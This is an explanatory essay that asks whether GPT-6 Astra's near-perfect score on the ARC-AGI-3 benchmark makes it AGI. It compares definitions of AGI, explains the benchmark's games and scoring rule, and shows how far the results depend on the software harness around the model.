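# Would a model that solves a general intelligence benchmark be AGI?

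## What are AGI and a general intelligence benchmark?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with the breadth of human ability, and a general intelligence benchmark is a test meant to measure how close a system has come to it. In September 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on one such test, ARC-AGI-3, which was made by the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation. The foundation's post announcing the score, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, celebrates a milestone but says of the model that "we are not claiming that it is AGI".

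In April, Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* presented ARC-AGI-3 as an alarm for AGI's arrival. At Astra's launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that people may one day date the creation of AGI to about this time and perhaps to this model, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. ARC Prize, however, maintains that it said from the start that a solved benchmark would not prove AGI. The disagreement is partly about Astra, but it also depends on what a benchmark can measure and which definition of AGI one uses.

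### Benchmarks, hidden tasks and harnesses

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which introduced the ARC series, credits benchmarks with much of AI's progress, because anyone can repeat the measurement and every team faces the same test. It also warns that people who optimise for a single number tend to take shortcuts on everything the number doesn't measure.

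The crudest shortcut is to know the answers. If the tasks are public, a developer can solve them by hand and write the solutions into the program. Copies can also end up in a model's training data, which researchers call contamination. Test makers therefore keep some tasks hidden. ARC Prize has public sets that anyone can study, semi-private sets for testing commercial models through their makers' online interfaces (with some risk of leakage), and fully private sets for its prize competition. The foundation reports record scores only from the hidden sets, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), its technical report on the 2025 competition. Astra's 99.9% comes from a semi-private set.

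A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. *PotARCin* (2026), a study of how robustly models solve ARC puzzles, describes ARC-AGI-1, the oldest test in the series, as nearly saturated. It is easy to read too much into saturation, because a test can't measure how far a system's ability exceeds what a maximum score requires. A thermometer that stops at 40 degrees likewise gives the same reading at 41 as at 90.

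A score depends on the harness as well as the model. The harness is the software a language model needs to play a game or carry out a long task. It passes the model observations, manages its memory and gives it tools. Astra got its 99.9% with a harness that preserved its earlier reasoning from one request to the next, and 62.7% with a plainer one.

### Skill and the ability to acquire it

Chollet wrote a new benchmark because he thought that existing ones mostly measured skill, which a machine can have without intelligence. Chess is the clearest example. In the 1970s, many researchers believed that a machine would need the whole range of rational human thought, including planning and learning, to win at chess. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, then the best player in the world. Its engineers had built in the chess knowledge and a procedure for searching through moves, and neither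 was useful for anything except similar board games.

Training can produce the same result. A program that starts with almost no knowledge of chess can become strong by playing far more games than a person could play in a lifetime. As a limiting case, Chollet describes a kind of lookup table that stores a good response for each of a huge number of situations and meets each new situation with the response for the most similar stored one. With unlimited data, such a table could "solve" any video game while hardly generalising. He calls this "buying" skill, which can be done with either built-in knowledge or training data.

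We can usually infer that a skilled person is intelligent. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it, and the ability they used to learn chess would also help them learn many other things. This inference can fail for a program, which may play chess well without having learned it.

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill at tasks that neither it nor its developers knew in advance. If two systems start with the same built-in knowledge and get the same amount of practice at an unfamiliar game, the one that ends up playing better is more intelligent. In his formal version, which uses algorithmic information theory, a system's intelligence is higher the more the new situations differ from those it has already met, and lower the more prior knowledge and practice it needed. He claims only that researchers can act on this definition,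 not that it is the one true definition.

### The grid puzzles and core knowledge

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, was Chollet's attempt to test for this. Each task shows the solver a few unfinished coloured grids, each paired with its finished version, with no explanation. The solver must then complete a new grid with a different layout. In one task, for example, the unfinished grids have a short diagonal line with a red obstacle in its path. In the finished versions, the line extends until it hits the obstacle, then bounces off in a new direction.

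Every puzzle in the set has its own rule. Each cell takes one of ten colours, grids can be up to 30 by 30, and a puzzle comes with 3.3 worked pairs on average. The solver has to choose the size of the answer grid as well as its contents, and gets no credit unless every cell is right. Under the 2019 rules, it had three attempts and was told only whether each was right or wrong. The score is the share of puzzles solved. In Chollet's terms, the worked pairs are the experience and the rule is the new skill, so each puzzle tests whether the solver can learn from about three examples.

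No test can do without prior knowledge, and Chollet's answer was to list what his puzzles assume. He took the list from core knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology about what human beings understand from birth:

- Objects hold together, persist when something hides them, and act on one another by contact.
- Some objects are agents that pursue goals.
- Small quantities can be counted, compared, added and subtracted.
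- Space has a simple geometry of lines, symmetries, distances, and insides and outsides.

Solving the rebounding-line puzzle requires understanding objects, contact and a little geometry, but not language, learned symbols such as arrows, or what a cat is. This restriction is meant to keep a person's schooling or a model's training on most of the internet from helping. Chollet concedes that psychologists have not settled which priors are innate, and that the puzzles may not capture them correctly.

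ARC-AGI-2, which the foundation released in March 2025, keeps the grid format but requires longer reasoning. A solver may have to apply several rules in sequence or work out what a shape stands for. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on its newest test, puts the average human solving time at about 30 seconds for an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about 300 seconds for an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle. Ordinary people can still solve the puzzles. Two people who took the private ARC-AGI-1 set scored 97% and 98%, and the foundation kept only those ARC-AGI-2 tasks that at least two members of the public had solved without training.

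### Four definitions of AGI

ARC Prize builds on the definition of intelligence in Chollet's paper to define AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently. To show that a system meets this definition, one would fix a level of skill, such as that of a human expert, and compare how much practice the system and a typical person need to reach it, across the whole range of things people can learn. No finite test covers that range, so any benchmark is a sample of it, and much of the later argument is about how good the sample is. A speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) raises a more basic doubt, questioning whether the everyday notion of intelligence is just efficient learning, but grants that efficient learning is a manifestation of it.

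OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* points out that this definition has two parts: the system must be capable across many kinds of work, and it must do that work without a person directing each action. Showing that a system meets the definition would require comparing it with human workers in each occupation, on whole jobs rather than exam questions. OpenAI did not specify whether "most" refers to occupations, hours or wages, and the three could give different dates for AGI. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* uses a looser wording, systems "generally smarter than humans", without specifying how to measure this.

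In *Position*, a Google DeepMind paper, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) object that defining AGI by economic value leaves out abilities that are hard to price, such as emotional intelligence. They also think the definition should not depend on deployment, since legal or ethical concerns may prevent people from deploying a capable system. They replace the single threshold with a grid that rates systems by performance and by generality, which is either narrow or general. Performance has five levels: "Emerging" (equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person), "Competent" (at least the 50th percentile of adults who have the skill), "Expert" (the 90th), "Exceptional" (the 99th) and "Superhuman" (better than everyone). Deep Blue is Exceptional but narrow, which illustrates Chollet's complaint about chess.

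In this scheme, "AGI" covers a wide range of levels. Morris and colleagues classed the 2023 ChatGPT as "Emerging AGI", thought that many traditional definitions fitted "Competent AGI", and matched OpenAI's labour-based threshold to "Exceptional AGI". Two people who agree on all the facts about a system can still disagree about whether it is AGI if they have different levels in mind.

The evidence that a system belongs in a given row would be its percentile scores on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. Morris and colleagues offer no benchmark and name no pass mark. They note that testers can show a system falls short by finding tasks that people can typically do and it cannot, but showing that it qualifies takes a broad suite of tasks to which testers keep adding. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel have criticised the split into narrow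 and general as too coarse and proposed five levels of generality instead. Their criticism of the table seems right to me, though using five levels makes generality harder to measure.

Chollet and Morris disagree about whether it matters how a system acquired its abilities. Morris and colleagues judge a system by its capabilities, regardless of the process behind them. Chollet considers a system less intelligent if it needed vastly more training to reach the same level. Their views are closer than this suggests, because Morris and colleagues cite Chollet's paper when they make learning new skills essential to generality.

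Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, start from the study of human minds. AGI, for them, is an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They take their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from more than a century of statistical work on human test results. There are ten, each worth 10 points out of 100:

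- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- on-the-spot reasoning
- working memory
- long-term memory storage
- long-term memory retrieval
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- speed

A score of 100 signifies AGI. The score would be based on many separate tests, much like those psychologists give to people. Physical skills and specialised professional expertise do not count towards it, so a system could score 100 without meeting OpenAI's definition of AGI.

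Adding up points would give a total of 90 to a system with full marks on nine abilities and zero for storing new memories, although a person with that profile would need constant care. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues for treating general intelligence as adequacy across all the abilities, and shows how the total changes with the method of averaging. Under a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together, the same system would get zero. Chollet had a different concern about such batteries, arguing in 2019 that tests of generality should leave out acquired abilities such as reading and writing because they are hard to distinguish from skills.

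### One score under four definitions

The table sets the definitions against a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, whose puzzles are small interactive games.

| Definition | What a claimant would have to measure | What the score contributes |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Prize, after Chollet | Practice needed to reach human skill, over everything people can learn | Direct evidence, for one family of tasks |
| OpenAI's charter | Unsupervised performance against human workers in most paid work | No direct evidence |
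| Morris and colleagues | Percentile among skilled adults on most cognitive tasks | Evidence on learning new skills, one of the abilities required |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten cognitive abilities, each tested separately | Mainly part of on-the-spot reasoning, which is worth 10 points of 100 |

If the games are a fair sample of everything people can learn, a model that scores 99.9% on them could count as AGI under ARC Prize's definition. ARC Prize does not accept that they are a fair sample. Under the definition of Hendrycks and colleagues, the same score would leave most of the 100 points untested even if the sample were fair. It would not even guarantee all the points for reasoning, which includes working out what other people believe.

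A system can also meet some definitions of AGI and still fail a general intelligence benchmark. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of families of AGI definitions, describes a system that outperforms an educated adult on knowledge-heavy tasks but solves almost no ARC puzzles. Something close to this has already happened. In 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that the language models of the day, including GPT-4, were already AGI because they could discuss and attempt such a wide range of things. Yet *ARC-AGI-3* reports that in March 2026, language models that answer without reasoning first still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1.

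## How does ARC-AGI-3 work, and what happened when GPT-6 Astra solved it?

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small video games that designers at ARC Prize built by hand. Solvers of the older grid puzzles had all the evidence from the start, but players of these games have to act to get any, because there are "no instructions, no rules, and no stated goals" (ARC Prize, *Announcing ARC-AGI-3*, 2026).

### The games

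The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours, and makes one move at a time. Depending on the game, a move can be a press of one of five keys, an undo, or a click on a cell. The player then sees the new grid, sometimes after a short animation. Nothing happens between moves, so quick reflexes don't help. People play on a screen, while models receive each grid as text.

The prompt that ARC Prize gave models at launch, which *ARC-AGI-3* reproduces, told them that they were playing a game and that their goal was to win. It did not tell them what winning involved. In one public game, cd82, one key rotates a bucket and another dips it in paint, and the player wins by reproducing a pattern in the top left corner. That sentence gives away most of what a first-time player has to work out. (Even the names are four-character codes, because a descriptive name might reveal the aim.)

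ARC Prize wants the games to test four abilities together. The player has to explore, since they only get information by making moves. They also have to build a model of the game that predicts what a move will do, work out what counts as winning, and plan how to win, revising the plan when something unexpected happens. The grid puzzles mostly tested the ability to build a model.

Every game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, which a player can sometimes clear by luck. Later levels introduce new mechanics and combine them with earlier ones. In the game ar25, for example, the first level involves mirrored movement, and the second lets the player move the line of reflection. Someone who cleared the first level without understanding the mirror will probably get stuck on the second.

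The designers limited themselves to the core knowledge that Chollet listed for the grid puzzles. They used no letters, numbers or recognisable drawings, and no conventions such as green for "go". They considered two games too similar if a single program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. They also tried up to a million random moves in each game to make sure that luck would not get a player past the tutorial.

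Of the 135 games, 25 are public, 55 are semi-private and 55 are fully private. ARC-AGI-2 had the opposite balance, with about ten public tasks for each private one. The public games are easier and share few mechanics with the others, so practising on them should help only to a limited extent. ARC Prize excludes scores on the public games from its official leaderboard.

### The scoring rule

ARC Prize scores action efficiency so that it doesn't reward a program for eventually finishing some levels by trying every possible move. It counts the moves a player needs the first time it plays a game, including those spent finding out how the game works, and compares the total with a human baseline. Only moves in the game count, so a model can think for as long as it likes before each one without losing points.

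The score for a level is the square of the human number of moves divided by the AI's number:

level score = (human actions / AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1.15

An AI that needs twice as many moves as the baseline scores 25% on the level, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. Each level is weighted by its number, so later levels count more. The score for a game is the weighted average of its level scores, but it cannot exceed the weighted share of levels that the AI completed. The benchmark score is the unweighted average of all the game scores.

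Suppose a simplified game has five levels with human baselines of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 moves. An AI finishes the first four in 10, 40, 30 and 80 moves and fails the fifth.

| Level and weight | Human baseline | AI's moves | Level score | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | 1.00 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 40 | 80 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 50 | not finished | 0 | 0 |

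The weights add up to 15 and the last column adds up to 5.5, so the AI scores 5.5/15, or 36.7%, even though it finished four of the five levels, two of them at human pace. Perfect efficiency on those four levels would have raised its score only to 10/15, or 66.7%.

Because the maximum score for a level is 1.15, an AI can use a strong level to make up for a slightly weaker one in the same game. It gets the full 1.15 by beating the baseline by about 7%, and beating it by more adds nothing. If the AI in the example had scored 1.15 on each of the first four levels, it could have taken 59 moves instead of 50 on the last one and still scored 100% for the game. So a perfect score doesn't quite require matching people on every level.

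ARC Prize also stops a run when the AI has used five times the human number of moves on a level, because testing is expensive. Finishing the level after that would earn at most 4%, so the cutoff has little effect on that level's score. But a player can only reach a level by finishing the one before it, so an AI that needed six times the human number of moves on level two would never get to try level three. The foundation acknowledges that the cutoff may lower scores somewhat.

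### What "humans score 100%" means

According to the launch announcement, "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." The 100% does not mean that ARC Prize found that a typical person finishes all the games.

The foundation tested members of the public in 90-minute sessions at a centre in San Francisco. It recorded 486 participants (458 in a later post), 414 candidate games and 2,893 attempts. Participants received a fixed fee of $115 to $140, plus $5 for each game they solved. They had one attempt at each game, with a limit of 30 minutes, and nobody told them the test was related to AI. The median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes.

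About ten people tried each game, and a game qualified for the benchmark only if at least two of them, working independently, finished every level. "Humans score 100%" means that every game in the benchmark passed this check. The claim is partly true by construction, because designers had to revise or drop games that people could not solve. This is a sensible way to build a test of things that people can do and machines can't, but it doesn't measure how well the average person does.

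ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for the 25 public games. Participants made 342 attempts and finished the whole game in 145 of them, or 42%. All ten players solved the easiest game, r11l. Only two of 14 solved bp35, and another four completed eight of its nine levels. Two of 12 finished sp80, and most of the others did not get far. Success rates on the hidden games may well be lower, because ARC Prize made those games harder.

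No official figure exists for how an average person would score under the rule that applies to AI. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI estimated from the public game logs that the average tester would score 48%. The company was defending a low score for one of its own models, so a low human average suited its argument. But the estimate is plausible, given that people finished fewer than half of the games they tried. A model that scores close to 100% has therefore done better than the typical participant.

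In March 2026, ARC Prize compared the AI's move count on each level with a baseline set by the second-best human player. In April, it switched the baseline to the median player (the "upper median", in the paper's terms) and raised the maximum score for a level from 1.00 to 1.15. It gave two reasons for the changes. The second-best result partly measured luck, because in at least one level an unlucky early choice could put the lowest move count out of reach however well someone played afterwards. Also, a player who comfortably beat the baseline on every level but one still scored less than 100%. ARC Prize estimated the combined effect at about half a percentage point for both people and AI, which was small for people but more than any model's total score at the time.

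The median excludes people who gave up or ran out of time, so the baseline is closer to typical performance among those who completed the level than among everyone who tried it. On the hardest levels, it comes from very few players. On the last level of sp80, it depends on two people, who were presumably better at the game than the ten who did not finish.

### Objections to the scoring

The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* pointed out at launch that people and machines were scored on different scales. The human score of 100% means that a few people out of ten could finish each game, while the AI score measures how efficiently one system plays all of them.

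In a much harsher forum post, *momom2's Shortform*, momom2 called the contrast between 100% and under 1% "basically p-hacking", meaning that ARC Prize had picked the statistics that gave it the result it wanted. The commenter argued that the human baseline is noisy, since it is close to the best possible play on some levels and far from it on others. Squaring lowers any score below human level, and the weights concentrate the points on the hardest levels, so a model halfway to human performance appears to have made very little progress. Because the maximum score also hides any superhuman performance, momom2 thought the score was close to a yes-or-no answer to whether a system matches good human players.

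ARC Prize argues that, without the square, a system needing twice as many moves as a person would still get half the points, which would blur the difference between near-human play and clearly worse play. This is a reason to penalise inefficiency, but it doesn't make low scores easier to interpret. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best score in March, at 0.37%. Over 55 games, a system would get roughly that score by clearing only the tutorial level of four six-level games at human pace. Another system might get the same score by making real but slow progress in many games.

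Chollet replied on X to a related complaint, that models had done badly only because ARC Prize gave them a basic prompt and no supporting software. According to The Decoder, he argued that the "general" in AGI means facing any new task and solving it independently. Ordinary people manage these games without instructions or tools, so a true AGI should not need special help either. In his view, either AGI is possible and such a system will eventually solve ARC-AGI-3, or AI is an automation tool that will always need human help with each new task. OpenAI took a third position in July, that a system can be general and still need its own memory to play.

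The statistical objections matter more for the March scores than for the September scores. By momom2's own account, the measure is most informative near human level, and squaring cannot turn a mediocre performance into 99.9%. The only remaining criticism at the top of the scale is that the score can't distinguish a system that just matches the baseline from one far above it.

### From under 1% to 99.9%

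All the models that ARC Prize tested at launch scored below 1%. Two newer models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (0.43%) and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 (0.18%), also scored below 1%, and in May the foundation reviewed 160 recordings of them. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that the most common failure was identifying what a move did without using this to understand the game. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 had found how to rotate the bucket and how to dip it by its sixth move, but it never combined the two.

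The models also mistook the games for ones in their training data. GPT-5.5 treated ls20, a game about key combinations, as the arcade game Breakout. Success could also mislead them. Opus 4.7 cleared the first level of ka59 using the false theory that a click teleported its character. The game actually involved pushing and matching shapes, but the first level didn't require this. The model kept its theory in level two and never recovered.

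Scores then rose quickly. Part of the early rise may reflect a change in the test conditions. When Anthropic's Opus 4.8 reached 1.5%, ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* mentioned a new prompt that explicitly invited models to carry notes forward. The foundation did not retest the six earlier models because doing so would have cost an estimated $40,000. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. Two weeks later, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% and finished five public games that no model had beaten before, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). The foundation had time to test it at only one setting, so it might have scored higher at another.

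GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September. ARC Prize tested it on the 55 semi-private games with two harnesses. Under the Standard harness, which is the same for every provider, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long conversations. Astra has six settings for how much it reasons, and ARC Prize published results for all of them. Each run cost about $26,000 to $50,000 under the Standard harness and about $17,000 to $23,000 under the Provider Adapter.

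| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best score under each harness was a record. Under the Standard harness, more reasoning effort mostly raised the score, though "none" did better than "low". Under the Provider Adapter, reasoning effort made hardly any difference, and even the lowest score was 96.7%. A single game is worth 1.8 points, so the differences between 98% and 99.9% are too small to show which setting is best.

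ARC Prize's *Results*, a running list of scores, gives the score for Astra's best run to another decimal place, as 99.95%. The missing 0.05% is about 3% of one game's score. Under the scoring rule, failing only the last level of a ten-level game would have lost Astra 18% of that game's score, and more in a shorter game. So unless some hidden game is far longer than the public ones, which have six to ten levels, Astra completed every level of all 55 games and lost points only for efficiency.

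Other companies caught up within ten weeks. The same list contains these later results, among others:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Company | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 September | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Anthropic | 72.44% |
| 29 September | GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI | 96.37% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 97.46% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 97.72% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 99.09% |
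| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | OpenAI | 100.00% |

The list does not show which harness each model used. Astra's entry matches its Provider Adapter result, so the other high scores may also depend on the providers' own memory management. If so, those scores are not comparable with the 30.16% for Opus 5 or the 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Many current models still fail the test. In October, an updated DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2, but 5.81% on ARC-AGI-3. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small, released in November, scored 96.5%, 81.7% and 2.55% on the same tests. Being good at the grid puzzles evidently doesn't make a model good at the games, which suggests that ARC-AGI-3 measures something the older tests missed. Some of the gap may come from the harness here too.

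### How Astra played

ARC Prize compared Astra's efficiency with people's using the run that scored 98.6%, which was at maximum effort under the Provider Adapter harness. Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average.

The foundation had not expected this. Before the launch, it hypothesized that action efficiency would continue to separate people from AI, with AI needing far more exploration than people even in games it could solve. This seemed reasonable because the two best entries in a 2025 preview competition had searched through as many moves as they could. The winner scored 12.58% on three hidden games.

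ARC Prize now says the hypothesis still holds for brute-force methods but not for frontier models, which show a more "binary-like pattern". They either fail to understand a game or understand it and play about as efficiently as people do. The models in the May recordings, which pursued wrong theories for hundreds of moves, fit the first case, and Astra fits the second. Efficiency, which was supposed to be the hard part of the test, seems to have come with understanding.

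Some of Astra's advantage over people in number of moves could come from thinking more before each move rather than from learning faster. Moves lower the score but thinking doesn't, which favours a player that thinks a lot before moving. A person can press a key in a fraction of a second, so people naturally find out what a key does by pressing it, whereas a model may reason at length and save the move. But Astra scored 96.7% with reasoning effort set to "none", so long deliberation before each move can't be the whole explanation.

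Measured by cost, Astra was less efficient than people. Its best run cost $18,817, or about $342 per game, which is about 27 times the roughly $12.78 per game attempted that ARC Prize paid its human testers before bonuses. The gap would be larger if the human cost included only the electricity equivalent of the energy their brains used, which the foundation puts at less than a tenth of a cent per game. ARC Prize's definition of AGI requires learning "as efficiently as a human can", and whether Astra did so on these games depends on whether efficiency is measured in moves or dollars.

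Astra's notes give some idea of how it solved the benchmark. While playing, the model wrote down object positions, rules and unfinished plans in its own shorthand. In the game s5i5, where the player changes the lengths of coloured mechanisms, it wrote `extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1`. It planned to lengthen the mechanism in colour 8 to three units, then pull colour 10 back to two, then shorten colour 8 to one. Another note listed the coordinates of the cell to click for each operation. In wa30, the model recorded the turn number, its character's position and direction, and that the character was carrying nothing.

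Notes like these address the main failure from May because they turn separate observations into a working description of the game, covering what each control does and the order in which to use them. ARC Prize had seen similar behaviour in other models, but found Astra's notes unusually precise and dense. Opus 5 had already translated games into algebra and written equations for reflections, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reported in July. The notes are only a partial record of Astra's reasoning, because OpenAI hides the rest.

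In a separate experiment, which produced neither of the headline scores, ARC Prize let Astra write and run code using a third harness called PRO-LONG. The model built a new set of tools for each game. In tu93, a maze with guards and moving patrols, it first wrote a program for finding routes, then added programs for handling combat, predicting the patrols, and checking its predictions against what happened in the game. A commenter, momom2, had predicted something like this in the spring, writing that ARC-AGI-3 would become "pretty trivial" once developers trained models to build their own harness at the start of any task. The human testers had neither code nor a scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats the PRO-LONG results as those of the model and its tools combined.

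### What OpenAI and ARC Prize said

The launch post, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, says the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score" but does not call it AGI. At a briefing for reporters, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra qualified, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

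OpenAI's post also makes the jump look larger than it was. Its comparison table puts Astra's 99.9% next to 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Opus 5, but both older models were tested under the standard conditions. A footnote explains that OpenAI ran Astra with a harness that changes two settings "to better match real-world performance". Astra scored 62.7% under the standard conditions, a figure the post omits. That is still twice the score of Opus 5 and eight times that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

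OpenAI and ARC Prize hardly disagree about the result. OpenAI's post quotes ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, who says that Astra was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark" and that it is the best model the foundation has ever tested. ARC Prize's page describes a "noticeable step-function change in frontier model capabilities". The two organisations disagree only about whether to call Astra AGI. The foundation doesn't, because it considers the games too narrow and tidy to represent the real world.

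Some of ARC Prize's earlier publicity made the benchmark sound more closely tied to AGI. In April, the foundation began a post on human performance by saying that AGI is here when a system can learn like a human, then presented the human data as proof that nobody had built such a system: "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." This is consistent with its September statement, because passing the benchmark could be necessary for AGI without being sufficient. But a reader who had accepted the gap between people and AI as the evidence that AGI had not been built could fairly expect closing that gap to count as evidence that it had.

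ARC Prize also expects a future AGI to solve the games under the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with that harness at launch, so it had not yet solved the test by that standard.

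## Did the model solve the test, or the software around it?

The gap between Astra's two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, came mainly from how much of its own earlier work the model could still use.

### What each harness keeps

Each turn works the same way under both harnesses. The harness sends the model the current grid and a history of the game. The model produces private reasoning, then a visible reply that ends with a move. The harness makes the move and sends back the new grid.

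The Standard harness adds the visible reply to the history and discards the private reasoning. It also limits the length of the history. According to OpenAI, which examined the harness in July, the oldest messages drop out once the conversation exceeds 175,000 characters. (*VISTA* (2026), a paper on a different harness, gives the limit as 175,000 tokens. This is nearly the same, because OpenAI's models read each cell of a grid as about one token.)

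A grid has 4,096 cells, so the history has room for about 40 grids at most. Games last much longer. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that its agent took a median of 157 moves to finish sb26, one of the shortest games it reliably finished. By the end of such a game, a model under the Standard harness can see only about the last quarter of it. Old notes drop out along with old grids, so the model has to keep copying forward anything it needs to remember.

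The Provider Adapter harness keeps the private reasoning. It shortens long conversations by compaction, which replaces the older material with a summary instead of cutting it off.

Suppose a model playing cd82, the game with the bucket and the paint, works out the controls and the goal just before its seventh move. If its reasoning is discarded and its visible reply is only the name of a key, it starts the eighth move with a record of what it pressed but not why. It has to work out the game again and may reach a different conclusion, so to follow a 20-move plan, it must arrive at the same plan 20 times.

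OpenAI saw something like this when GPT-5.6 Sol played under the official harness. The model spent a long time on each move and made little progress. Once OpenAI retained the model's reasoning, the model thought less before each move and followed more coherent strategies.

A model can get around the problem by writing good notes, and the prompt includes a notice that its whole reply will carry over. But OpenAI trains its models to reason in private messages that stay in the conversation. The Standard harness therefore requires a note-taking habit that their training did little to encourage.

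### Astra with and without its memory

With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% under the Provider Adapter, 34 points more than at maximum effort under the Standard harness. The table shows how many points the Provider Adapter added at each setting and what ARC Prize paid for each run.

| Reasoning effort | Points added by the Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
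|---|---|---|---|
| max | 35.9 | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| xhigh | 39.1 | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| high | 45.1 | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| medium | 59.8 | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| low | 80.5 | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| none | 61.5 | $49,791 | $23,457 |

The "none" row complicates OpenAI's explanation. If the model does no private reasoning, the harness has none to discard, so most of the 61.5 points presumably come from compaction, which preserves the early part of the game. Astra may have done better with "none" than with "low" under the Standard harness because a model that can't reason in private has to reason in its visible reply, which the harness keeps. Neither ARC Prize nor OpenAI gives separate scores for the two features, so both explanations are guesses.

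More reasoning also made the runs cheaper overall, probably because a model that understands a game needs fewer moves to finish it. Memory saved money too. Astra solved the same game at the same effort setting under both harnesses in 167 cases, counting public and semi-private games at all settings. In those cases, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times faster.

### The same effect in other models

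OpenAI's July study enabled the same two features, retained reasoning and compaction, for GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 38.3% on the 25 public games. That score often appears next to Sol's official 7.8%, which ARC Prize measured on different games, the semi-private set. OpenAI also ran the official harness on the public games and got 13.3%, so the fair comparison is between 13.3% and 38.3%. The Decoder's headline, *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, has the same problem because it compares Sol's score on public games with the 30.2% that Opus 5 got on hidden games.

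It is also unclear which way to correct for the difference. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper calls the public games "materially easier", but ARC Prize says in its current testing policy that they are harder and that it expects systems to do better on the semi-private set. Under the official harness, Sol did better on the public games than on the semi-private set.

The gap is larger for Claude Opus 5, which has an official score of 30.16%. In August, NVIDIA reported a score of 100.00 for the same model inside AVO, agent software that the company had first used to speed up programs on its chips. AVO has a persistent memory and a supervisor that redirects the agent when it gets stuck. The system completed all 183 levels of the public games in 6,624 moves.

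NVIDIA's subtitle misleadingly presents this as raising Opus 5 from 30% to 100%. The reasoning setting and the evaluation setup also differed between the two scores, so the gap doesn't measure what AVO contributed, as the company itself warns further down.

In September, Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reported a similar result for Opus 5 on the public games, using an open-source toolkit for building agents. The software writes every move and grid to a log file. On each turn, the model starts afresh and can see its earlier reasoning only in files it wrote itself. It searches the log, writes and runs small programs to analyse it, and saves a list of moves for the software to play. So a model can do without retained reasoning if it has a complete record of the game and a good way to search it.

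### How much of the work the software does

*Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (Wu, Passenger and Song, 2026) describes the Strands run and six others that used the same loop on the public games. Opus 5 scored between 96.87% and 99.95% in three runs. The older Opus 4.7 scored 46.82%, and Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model, scored between 6.78% and 8.39%. The prompts and the number of moves allowed per turn also varied, so these were not controlled comparisons. But the gap of about 90 points between Opus 5 and Qwen seems too large for those differences to explain, so most of it probably comes from the models.

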